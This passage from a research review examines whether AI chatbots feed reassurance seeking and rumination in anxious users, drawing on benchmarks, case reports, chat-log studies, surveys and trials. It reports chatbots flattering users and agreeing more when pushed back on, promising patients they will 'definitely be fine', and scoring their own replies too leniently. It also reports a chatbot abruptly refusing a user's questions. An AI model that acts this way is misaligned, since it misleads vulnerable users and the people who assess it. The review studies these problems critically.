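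A correct answer should therefore not count as harmful if it claims no more than the evidence supports and nothing in the message suggests that the person has already heard it. The answer to the driver's first question about the bump meets that test, but the same answer to his third does not. When a scheme scores one reply to one message, a rater can tell the two apart only if the user mentions the earlier exchange.

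### Models that judge their own replies

In Wang's study, GPT-5.4 scored its own replies and those of the other models. The three human annotators checked only which posts were reassurance seeking, not GPT-5.4's scores, so the scores could make GPT-5.4 look better than it is. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score conversations that included their own, each model on average rated its own behaviour 0.9 points less concerning on a ten-point scale than the other three did.

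Chi and colleagues tested for the same problem by having both GPT-5.3 and Qwen score about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 gave slightly lower scores than Qwen for both good and bad behaviours, but every main result was the same with either scorer. Self-scoring may therefore shift the level of the scores more than the pattern. This makes the exact gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude in Wang's table uncertain. Self-scoring can't explain why GPT-5.4 gave itself the highest rate of all for keeping users engaged, and it doesn't directly affect the difference between Claude and the open-weight models.

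Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 doctors rated how concerning individual replies were, and two doctors who rated the same reply agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The doctors agreed slightly more with the model that served as judge (0.49) than with each other.

### What single replies leave out

Two chatbots might both tell the driver, after his first message, that he almost certainly hit a pothole. By his third message, one points out that he is asking the same thing again and suggests leaving it until morning, while the other keeps repeating the pothole answer. A test that scored only first replies would rate the two equally. It would also rank both below a chatbot that hedges every time, even if the hedging kept him up all night.

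*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) gives an example of how a model's support can drift from advice toward encouragement. A 16-year-old writes that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he doesn't know what to buy or where to find a parenting course. The model's early replies are mostly advice and information. By the third it is complimenting him, and the fourth ends by telling him he is going to be an amazing dad. When the model answers everything in a single reply, guidance and encouragement look balanced, with no sign of the drift.

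Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested how soon a model breaches its limits. They had GPT-5.2 play 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. Some patients followed a planned path from everyday stress to harder demands, and others adapted to any weakness in the model's last reply. About 88% of conversations ended in a breach with either approach, after an average of 9.2 turns with the planned path and 4.6 with the adaptive one.

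About half of the breaches were guarantees, such as telling the patient that he would definitely be fine. The share was 100% for patients with panic disorder and mostly between 60% and 90% for those with generalised anxiety or OCD. These shares partly reflect the design, because each patient's profile specified in advance what would count as a breach. The timing is more informative, because a model that gives no guarantee in its first reply may well give one in its fifth. Wang's figures could therefore understate how much certainty a persistent user ends up with.

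However, Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first breach. For a person seeking reassurance, the loop begins with the first guarantee. Their results can't show whether the model would have repeated that guarantee ten minutes later, or detected the repetition.

### Whether any test measures repeated reassurance

The simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues come closest to testing how chatbots respond to reassurance seeking. One of their simulated users has OCD and seeks reassurance for up to ten turns, and one of their scales measures whether the chatbot encourages avoidance or feeds a cycle of reassurance. When conversations with simulated OCD users went wrong, the problems were more often dependence, avoidance and reassurance than open harm to others or stigma, which fits the clinical account.

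But the judge saw only one user message and the reply to it when giving the turn-by-turn scores, so the same sensible answer would score about the same at the second turn and the ninth. The judge read whole conversations for the overall scores and could have considered repetition there, but those scores don't show how many times the chatbot answered the same doubt or whether it ever changed its approach.

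Other tests do not treat reassurance as a problem. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a model play nine vulnerable people who talked to Replika, a popular companion app, for up to 15 turns per scenario. Overall, 15% of Replika's replies were harmful, but none were in the scenarios written for people with generalised anxiety disorder, which drew on reassurance seeking and catastrophic thinking.

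Juneja and Lomidze take this as a sign that Replika handles anxiety more safely, by reassuring people without reinforcing unhealthy behaviour. If reassurance can itself maintain anxiety, the zero only means that Replika avoided the kinds of harm they had defined. Across all scenarios, nine in ten of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and few redirected the conversation or set a limit. Replika would probably have kept answering an anxious user who repeatedly asked for reassurance.

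*EmoHarbor* (2026) scores emotional support from the simulated user's point of view, including whether the user's mood improves and the problem seems resolved. A user who feels better after every answer would rate them all a success. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a more suitable user, a "cyberchondriac" patient who is never quite satisfied by reassurance and keeps returning to a self-diagnosis. But it tests how a model's estimates change as evidence accumulates, and its rules require the patient to add something new each time, which people in a reassurance loop often can't do.

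*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the newest models in these multi-turn tests. It tested 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in English and 500 in Chinese. Two of the ten abilities it scored are relevant to repetitive negative thinking. "Holding ambiguity" means staying with someone's uncertainty without rushing to fix it, and "calibrated challenge" means acknowledging the person's feeling before questioning their view.

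GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 shared the top of the English ranking, with overall scores of about 8.2, while the much older GPT-4o scored 5.8. Scores for holding ambiguity ranged from 3.1 to 8.6 out of 10. Even the best models were comparatively weak at challenging people to the right degree and helping them regulate their emotions. The most common failure was offering warmth in place of substance, such as empty encouragement or forced cheerfulness. The most common serious failure was promising too much.

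A model that can hold ambiguity should be better at leaving a doubt open, so these results give some reason to expect newer models to handle reassurance seeking better than older ones, but they don't establish it. The simulated users were not clinical cases, and none of the ten abilities covers how a model responds when a user repeats a question. Liu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning (the working-out many models do before replying), which some users will have on.

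None of these tests counts how often a model answers the same doubt. To do that, researchers would have to continue the conversation after the first confident answer. A simulated driver could ask about the bump ten times in different words, sometimes in a new chat, while the judge scored each reply in light of all the earlier ones. A second simulated user would need to ask ten questions that each called for new information, so that a model couldn't score well just by becoming less helpful to everyone who asks more than twice.

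## Case reports and users' own accounts

Users' own accounts sometimes show what a person does after a chatbot replies, such as going to bed or asking again ten minutes later. Tests of models can't show this because they end at the reply. A few detailed accounts are enough to establish that some people get caught in a loop with a chatbot, and to show what the loop looks like. They can't show how common this is, because people who post on a forum, see a psychiatrist or volunteer for an interview are not typical users. They also can't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse, because nobody knows how the same person would have done without it.

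### A hundred posts from an OCD forum

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) contains the largest collection of users' accounts. Grace Barkhuff, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has personal experience of OCD, searched a popular Reddit forum on the disorder for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 posts, most from 2025. People described obsessions about AI in 35 posts and compulsions involving it in 31. The other topics, covered in 38 posts, included warnings to forum members and the idea of using a chatbot to plan exposure exercises. Some posts belonged to more than one group.

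Nearly half of the obsessions were existential, such as a fear that AI would destroy the world. Other people feared being falsely accused of using AI to cheat, or worried that they had hurt a chatbot's feelings. Someone can have most of these fears without using a chatbot, so the posts about compulsions are more relevant here.

Two of the three kinds of compulsion Barkhuff found were reassurance seeking and confession. A poster who feared being pregnant sought reassurance by repeatedly asking AI about it. In confession, a person reveals a thought or an act to hear that it is acceptable. The driver would be confessing if he told the chatbot that he had glanced at the radio just before the bump. A confession may be harder to recognise than a request for reassurance because it need not contain a question.

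The third was getting the chatbot to make decisions. A 23-year-old had asked ChatGPT what to study, whether a past choice had been right, and what to do in old age. Barkhuff also counts someone who was anxious about writing to a supervisor and had ChatGPT phrase the emails. This example is less convincing because plenty of people without OCD do the same.

Many posters recognised their compulsions. They used words such as "reassurance" and "confess" as a therapist would, and asked other members how to stop. One said that Google also gave reassurance but ChatGPT would go into the specifics, and compared the habit to an addiction. Others came across reassurance without looking for it, because search engines now show AI answers alongside the results. A compulsion could also lead to a new obsession. One poster had found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT, then realised that the conversations weren't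 private and panicked about being unable to delete them.

Several people had switched to a chatbot from family or friends. The 23-year-old would otherwise have kept asking their parents. Another poster suspected that their friends thought they were better because the annoying questions had stopped, but the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead. A therapist who relied on the family's account of how often a patient asks for reassurance could also mistake such a switch for improvement.

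One poster who had been asking ChatGPT for reassurance wrote that it had stopped answering such questions entirely that day. Another reported that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff presents the two posts as a sign that chatbots are inconsistent, but the posters may have used different versions or had very different conversations. Barkhuff also doesn't report what the first poster did next. They may have opened another chatbot.

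Barkhuff coded the posts alone, so nobody else checked the categories, and the diagnoses were the posters' own. Barkhuff also used the posts that Reddit ranked as most relevant to the search, not a random sample. The 31 posts are therefore a share of posts that mention AI, and they don't measure how common this use of chatbots is among people with OCD.

The forum probably attracts more complaints about AI reassurance than praise for it. Its members tend to regard reassurance as a compulsion, and one who wrote that AI reassurance always ended their spirals expected downvotes. Another had felt more anxious since starting to ask ChatGPT for reassurance and asked whether ChatGPT was the cause. It might have been, but people also ask for more reassurance when they are already becoming more anxious.

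### How a work tool became a source of reassurance

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026), a case report, describes how a woman in her mid-20s, whom it calls Hailey, came to rely on generative AI. She had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well controlled with medication and therapy. She had friends and a job, and had done well at university without AI. But she had long distrusted her own judgement and often sought reassurance from other people.

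In the summer of 2024, one woman's boss suggested she use ChatGPT to write emails to customers. Over the next two years she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, often going through several drafts and asking "Does this read as aggressive?" and then "How about now?" She also began uploading messages from men she was dating to ask what they meant and whether a new partner was losing interest. While she was applying to graduate schools, she asked how likely she was to get in and whether she should have heard by now. After a breakup, she asked whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together.

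She could go days without ChatGPT when life was calm, but used it several times a day when it wasn't. She didn't use it to choose presents or plan a birthday, because she trusted her own judgement in those matters.

Asking ChatGPT about her applications increased Hailey's distress, yet she found it hard to stop. Armstrong describes the habit as having become partly automatic, with Hailey reaching for ChatGPT without thinking. Relief after each answer can't fully explain why she kept asking, but occasional relief may also have been enough to maintain the habit.

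Hailey knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. Then she asked, "Are you just saying that?" Some replies began with a warning that they would be hard for her to read. She found these more credible, but still sought confirmation that even these blunt replies weren't meant to please her.

A woman who had come to therapy for reasons other than AI said in one session, without prompting, that she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT. She used to be able to write an essay in a few hours after a night out, but now she stared at the screen. Her clinician asked whether she had lost the ability or the confidence. She decided it was mostly confidence, since she had managed without AI until adulthood and could learn to do so again.

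Armstrong reports no specific treatment for the chatbot use and no questionnaire scores, and doesn't say whether Hailey later used ChatGPT less or felt better. So the case shows how the habit grew and how she came to see it as a problem, but provides no evidence on how to treat the habit.

Surveys that ask about "emotional support" could also miss a case like Hailey's, because she might well have answered that she used ChatGPT for emails. But we can't establish from this case that ChatGPT made her more anxious, because she had sought reassurance before, and a breakup and graduate school applications would worry most people. Her loss of confidence in writing is more likely to be new, although Armstrong could not tell how far her skills had declined.

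### An invented patient and a real writer

The Society of Digital Psychiatry created the *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, a course for mental health professionals, with the journal *JMIR Mental Health*. Its teaching cases, including one that resembles a second case report, were "hypothetical composites, not real patients", according to *What SODP's Learning Collaborative Revealed* (Ledley and Granof, 2026). Ledley and Granof both helped to run the course.

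The invented patient, Ashton B., is a 17-year-old with OCD who fears skin cancer, which his father had when Ashton was about ten. He used to spend about three hours a day checking his skin, and a year of ERP-based therapy helped him a great deal. He then gets worse over two months while secretly uploading photographs of marks on his skin to an AI chatbot. The replies are medically reasonable and calm him briefly, but each new mark sets off more checking.

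None of this is evidence that such a thing has happened. But the case raises a good question for clinicians about whether the content of a chatbot's reply matters or whether checking is the problem whatever the reply. Ledley and Granof report that experienced clinicians disagreed about how to respond in every case they discussed.

A writer with OCD describes a loop closer to co-rumination in Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025). The writer's therapist had retired, and after some difficult weeks the writer had a severe panic attack and turned to ChatGPT. Its warm reply helped, and the writer returned repeatedly over the next few weeks. One evening the writer asked about low mood, ChatGPT asked how the last week or two had been, and they talked for an hour.

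The writer already knew that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion, but felt expert enough to use ChatGPT safely. The writer lost that confidence when ChatGPT repeatedly recommended a drastic and unwanted life choice. The writer concluded that ChatGPT had been enabling rumination, stopped using AI and contacted a new therapist. ChatGPT may have enabled it, but the writer was already declining, and had no therapist, before the first conversation.

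### Three years of panic attacks

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) is the most detailed account and among the more favourable. It is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher systematically examines their own experience. Pan has panic disorder, which involves recurrent attacks of sudden, intense fear, often with a racing heart or breathlessness that can feel like a heart attack. He documented 43 episodes between July 2023 and June 2026, used ChatGPT in 31 of them, and analysed 87 conversations about panic and related health concerns.

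Some answers had a lasting effect. During one episode his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling or numbness. He later found the same sensation less frightening and can't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. If his memory is right, the fear didn't keep coming back, as it usually does after reassurance. But in the same conversation ChatGPT mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which is unsafe.

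Another conversation began as a reassurance loop. Pan reported a high blood pressure reading, and ChatGPT told him that the number alone didn't indicate an emergency. His next reading was higher. This time ChatGPT addressed the danger but also pointed out that he was using the monitor to confirm that he was safe. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" normal, ChatGPT responded to that word and told him to stop measuring. He then said he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. He eventually felt better without medication, but his records don't show whether he stopped measuring.

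Pan classified 97 of 792 chatbot replies about panic and related symptoms as mainly trying to interrupt compulsive checking, and 114 as mainly giving reassurance. An ordinary chatbot can therefore recognise repeated checking and point it out, at least when the user reports each measurement.

Some of ChatGPT's replies also gave him more to check. After he took a prescribed sedative, ChatGPT listed serious reactions and warning signs, and he began to worry about the medicine just as his original panic was easing. Another time, it told him what readings he would need over the next 48 to 72 hours to stop monitoring his blood pressure. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria.

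Like some of Barkhuff's posters, Pan turned to friends and family less often. He called them much less during attacks, but he took this as a sign that he was coping better. The two people close to him whom he interviewed also thought he needed less immediate reassurance. The change may have been a relief for them too, as one said they could sleep badly for days when worrying about him from a distance.

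But they had helped in ways that ChatGPT mostly didn't, by changing the subject, suggesting he do something else, and encouraging him to take off the watch he was using to check his heart rate. Pan's counsellor worried that ChatGPT might agree with him too readily, and that relying on it could lead him to withdraw from people. Fewer calls to relatives are a good sign if the person has fewer doubts or can cope with them alone, but much less so if he has taken the same doubts elsewhere. Pan's records contain examples of both.

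Pan reports that his full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years. ChatGPT may have contributed, but he also saw a counsellor every month, took medication for much of the period and had supportive people around him. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's models during that time. Pan and colleagues therefore do not credit ChatGPT with the improvement. Pan alone coded and translated the conversations, so the classification of the replies depends on his judgement.

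### Interviews with people who have a diagnosis

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or OCD and used chatbots for support. Sixteen used them at least once a day. Many valued help with breaking an anxious spiral into steps. A 23-year-old man with depression and OCD said that when he was stressed, ChatGPT took him from "point A to C", giving him reasons not to worry, a way to understand the stress and ways to deal with it. When another man was worried about work, ChatGPT asked whether he could talk to his manager.

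These replies could affect a loop differently. A suggestion to talk to the manager gives the man something to do outside the conversation. A list of reasons not to worry may be more organised reassurance, and the 23-year-old could ask for a new list whenever the worry returned. He also said that ChatGPT "dissects" his thoughts. Purohit and Heuer see promise in this but warn that endless dissection could entangle people further in their thoughts, whereas therapy often aims to help them step back.

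The study's participants did not regard chatbots as a cure. Many said they would want a human in a crisis, and one woman said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral. All 20 were still using chatbots, so the study probably missed people who had stopped using them because the conversations made them feel worse.

*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more cautious views among 24 adults with OCD. Most wanted AI to assist clinicians, not replace them. One thought it could write the scripts that patients use in exposure and response prevention (ERP) to face a feared situation in their imagination. Others suggested it could collect information before a first appointment or detect early signs that someone was becoming ill.

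Participants worried about errors, privacy and the loss of human contact. Reassurance from chatbots was not a main theme of the study, but some participants valued reassurance from clinicians. During a flare-up, one found it very reassuring to hear from an expert that the symptoms didn't mean insanity. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that OCD itself may explain why reassurance mattered so much to the participants. The interviews took place in 2024 and covered health technology in general, with only one planned question about AI, so they are better evidence of what people with OCD wanted from AI in treatment than of what happens when they use a chatbot on their own.

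Interviews also depend on how well people know their own habits. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude how they used it for personal questions, such as interpreting someone's behaviour or making a decision, and compared their answers with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. The researchers didn't count how often anyone repeated a question, but people who misjudge what they mostly ask for may also misjudge how often they return to the same doubt.

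## Chat logs, surveys and trials

Chat histories show what people wrote to a chatbot over months, including conversations they have forgotten or would not mention in an interview. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Of these, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

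The two groups had used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 101 conversations for people with more symptoms and 106 for the rest, but they differed in what they talked about and when. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the topics and averaged each topic's share across participants.

| Share of conversations | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
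| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Showing negative self-focus | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Seeking emotional support (in a subset weighted towards health topics) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |

The label closest to rumination is negative self-focus, meaning sustained self-blame, hopelessness or a sense of worthlessness. It was almost three times as common among people with more symptoms, but appeared in only one in fifty of their conversations. The differences in support seeking, negative self-focus and night use remained after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age, gender and amount of use. Night use was still 4.6 percentage points higher among people with more symptoms, and Sehgal and colleagues mention anxious rumination, insomnia and shift work as possible reasons.

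ChatGPT's replies to people with more symptoms seemed slightly more uncritical (an average score of 1.58 against 1.42), but this difference disappeared after adjustment for topic, model version, date and other factors. Depression itself therefore probably doesn't make ChatGPT agree more. People with more symptoms may still get more agreement than others, because they more often raise subjects on which ChatGPT tends to agree, and adjusting for topic removes that part of the difference. The adjusted analysis also compared conversations instead of people, which gives frequent users more weight.

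ChatGPT recommended a professional about equally often to both groups (16.9% and 16.0%) in conversations about health and mental health. Sehgal and colleagues point out that each of a user's messages may look ordinary even when the history shows the same kind of distress returning month after month.

GPT-4o-mini also labelled reassurance seeking, which the researchers defined as asking whether something is okay, normal, safe or not one's fault. They report no comparison between the groups for this label. People with more symptoms had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations, but those conversations could have been about many different worries or the same one repeatedly. Participants completed the PHQ-8 only once, so the study can't show whether their symptoms grew or shrank as they used ChatGPT.

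### Companies' analyses of their own logs

AI companies have far more conversations to study than any university. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched over 3 million conversations with automatic classifiers for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence and similar states. They concentrated on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud. Most conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about someone who asks the same question many times a day.

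OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But emotional attachment is different from repetitive negative thinking. The driver in the invented example could keep asking about the bump without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

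Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) addresses more directly whether people feel better or worse as a conversation goes on. From about 4.5 million conversations, the company selected 131,484 in which users sought things like advice, counselling or company. For those with at least six user messages, a model rated the mood expressed in the user's first three messages and last three messages, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

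Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude doesn't generally reinforce negative emotional patterns. It is some evidence against the idea that people usually talk themselves into a worse mood with a chatbot, as the friends told to co-ruminate did in the experiment by Tudder and colleagues. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, people may describe a problem in upset language and then discuss it in calmer language without feeling any better. Those who become more upset may also stop writing.

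A rise in mood within a conversation can't show whether reassurance does harm, because reassurance brings relief at first whether or not it does harm later. If the driver opens a new chat ten minutes later, it counts as another conversation, perhaps with another improvement in mood. Anthropic's sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so the company couldn't follow people from one chat to the next. The six-message minimum also excluded anyone who asked one question, felt relieved and left.

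Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is more relevant to the woman whose friend left her out of a dinner. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often on this subject. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, against 9% of those where they didn't. So if the woman rejects a harmless explanation for her friend's curt messages, Claude becomes more likely to tell her what she already believes.

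Anthropic used these patterns to train newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half as much sycophancy in conversations about relationships as Opus 4.6. The company doesn't know what users did after the conversations, and users' ratings may not reveal harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations that found rare cases in which Claude undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. These users at first rated the conversations positively.

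### Surveys of use and symptoms

Surveys can reach people who would never donate their chats. The largest one here, reported in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026), covered 20,847 US adults in April and May 2025. It found that 10.3% used AI at least once a day, and that these daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

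An odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds here to a difference of about five percentage points. About 26% of people who used AI less than daily had symptoms at this level, so the ratio implies about 31% among those who used it at least daily. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points higher, so symptoms didn't keep rising with use.

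Personal use was associated with more symptoms, whereas use for work or school was not. But 87% of the daily users reported personal use, which can mean anything from planning a holiday to confessing an intrusive thought. Perlis and colleagues also found that time spent on social media didn't explain the association between daily AI use and symptoms.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (standardised coefficient 0.04), but so did those who used it for help with writing (0.06) or programming (0.06). Co-rumination would not easily explain the programming result, and associations this small may reflect little more than differences in students' assignments.

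Researchers find stronger associations when they ask about dependence on AI instead of use. Among medical students in *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, dependence had a correlation of 0.34 with anxiety and 0.32 with depression. Part of these correlations may come from the questions themselves, since someone who generally feels insecure is also likely to report feeling insecure without AI.

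Bo Hu and colleagues surveyed 516 Chinese users of conversational AI, as Hedrih (2023) reports in *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent*. People who ruminated more also reported more problematic use, meaning excessive and addictive use. The results were consistent with a chain in which social anxiety leads to loneliness, loneliness to rumination, and rumination to problematic use. But Hu and colleagues measured everything at the same time, and a chain running the other way could produce the same correlations. The study also counted voice assistants such as Siri as conversational AI, although they can't hold a long conversation about a personal problem.

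### Whether distress or chatbot use comes first

All of these associations could arise because distress leads people to use chatbots, rather than because chatbot use causes distress. Perlis and colleagues state that their results fit both explanations equally well, and would also fit a third factor that causes both distress and chatbot use.

Researchers can get further by questioning the same people more than once. In what statisticians call a cross-lagged model, they use both earlier measurements to predict each later one:

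later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

If b is positive and two pupils depend equally on AI in March, the more distressed one will tend to be more dependent by the autumn. If d is positive and two pupils are equally distressed in March, the one who depends more on AI will tend to be more distressed by the autumn. The terms with a and c are there because people who score high on something usually still score high on it later.

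In a study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence (b), but AI dependence did not predict worse mental health (d), according to Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. This is the pattern one would expect if distress leads to AI dependence rather than the reverse. The adolescents' reasons for using AI, especially to escape their feelings and to find social connection, partly explained the link. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that the study also considered entertainment and practical purposes. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts this one-way result with research on internet addiction, where the influence appears to run in both directions.

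This is a good reason to doubt that the survey associations mainly show harm from chatbots, but a weaker reason to dismiss the reassurance cycle. Each round may take ten minutes, so a study that questions people months apart could easily miss the cycle. The adolescents' dependence scores also covered much more than reassurance. An effect confined to a few pupils with OCD would hardly change the average for a whole sample.

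*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* comes a little closer, because its measure of dependence includes relying on AI feedback for reassurance. The researchers surveyed students three times and expected those who depended more on AI to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings more, and so become more anxious. Instead, the more dependent students avoided them less, and less avoidance was associated with lower anxiety later. The researchers suggest that their scale may have picked out students who were working hard with AI on tasks that others put off, and they don't conclude that dependence is protective. Reassurance about an essay may help a student hand it in, but the driver has no such task to finish.

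### Trials of chatbot use

Random assignment avoids the problem of reverse causation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which OpenAI and MIT researchers assigned 981 adults to nine groups for 28 days. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Within each format, a third of them discussed whatever they liked, a third got a daily personal topic and a third got an impersonal one.

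The table gives regression coefficients for three of the outcomes. A positive number means more of the problem at the end of the trial, after adjusting for its level at the start.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on AI | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
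| More time per day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic were small, and the advantages of voice faded among people who talked for longer each day. The bottom row has attracted the most concern, but the researchers didn't assign people to spend more time with the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result. The other comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment either, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, and the type of chatbot affected how long people talked (4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with the engaging voice).

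Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The trial also wasn't designed to detect a loop. It didn't measure rumination, worry or reassurance seeking, and one of the personal topics was what the participant felt most grateful for. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. A similar 28-day trial with nine groups, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), recorded whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues and found that these preferences shifted even among people who hadn't chosen AI support. Such a shift could matter for people who seek reassurance, if they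 start asking a chatbot that keeps giving it instead of a friend who would eventually refuse.

*AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Meilan Hu and colleagues with 150 university students in Singapore. In one session, the students wrote in a document for ten minutes about a recent irritation. In another, they told a chatbot about one as if texting a friend. The sessions were a week apart, in random order. Students felt less anger and frustration after talking to the chatbot than after writing alone, but they felt no less sad or lonely, and no better supported. They answered the questions straight after each session, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted. Since the students put their feelings into words both times, the results suggest that the chatbot's replies helped.

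In another trial, the benefit lasted longer. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot that tries to change unhelpful beliefs about a breakup. A week after a single session, participants were less distressed than a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The difference was smaller after a month but still present. Insight from the session seemed to explain part of the effect, which fits Nils and Rimé's finding that reframing still helped two days later while sympathy did not. Some participants found the chatbot's challenges to their beliefs uncomfortable, and others valued them. Participants also asked for shorter replies with fewer questions.

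Nagata and colleagues cite research on the opposite kind of reply. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. For the woman and her friend, that could make reconciliation less likely, even if the conversation cheered her up.

In *Moodie*, Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026) measured rumination, among other outcomes, in a small trial. They recruited 21 young people with a strong fear of missing out, the worry that others are having rewarding experiences without them. For a week, ten used Moodie, a chatbot designed to help with this fear, and eleven used ordinary GPT-4o. Both groups were to talk about the fear for at least 15 minutes a day. Moodie let users switch between emotional support and practical suggestions, and offered coping strategies such as doing something else when they felt the urge to check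 social media.

After the week, participants reported ruminating less (F(1, 20) = 9.13, p < .01) and blaming themselves less. If talking to a chatbot about being left out always fed rumination, one would expect the opposite. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and Tsai and colleagues had selected people whose fear was strong at the time, some of whom would probably have felt better a week later anyway. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Neither chatbot did better than the other, though with so few participants, a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

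The interviews suggest effects that a rumination score might miss. One Moodie user planned to go back to it whenever the fear returned. A GPT-4o user complained that it would offer a tip and some encouragement and then stop, leaving nothing to reply to. Tsai and colleagues count this against GPT-4o because it discouraged people from opening up, but it could be an advantage for someone who can't stop analysing why a friend didn't invite her.

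### Relief after one session and harm over weeks

The short trials are consistent with the theory of reassurance, which predicts that relief comes first and doubt returns later. The venting experiment and Anthropic's analysis of mood both end before a doubt has had time to return.

Chatbot conversations also differ in how they work. The breakup trial gave users one session with a chatbot that disputes beliefs, and they then had to manage without it. Someone who seeks reassurance from a general-purpose chatbot usually gets support for a conclusion he has already heard, and he can start another session immediately. It's quite possible that one session of reframing helps for a month even though a month of reassurance makes things worse.

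Averages can also hide a small group who are getting worse. If 95 people in 100 improve by two points on a scale and five worsen by ten, the average still improves by 1.4 points. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's logs suggest that emotional use is concentrated in a few people. A trial whose participants average five minutes a day may include hardly any of these people.

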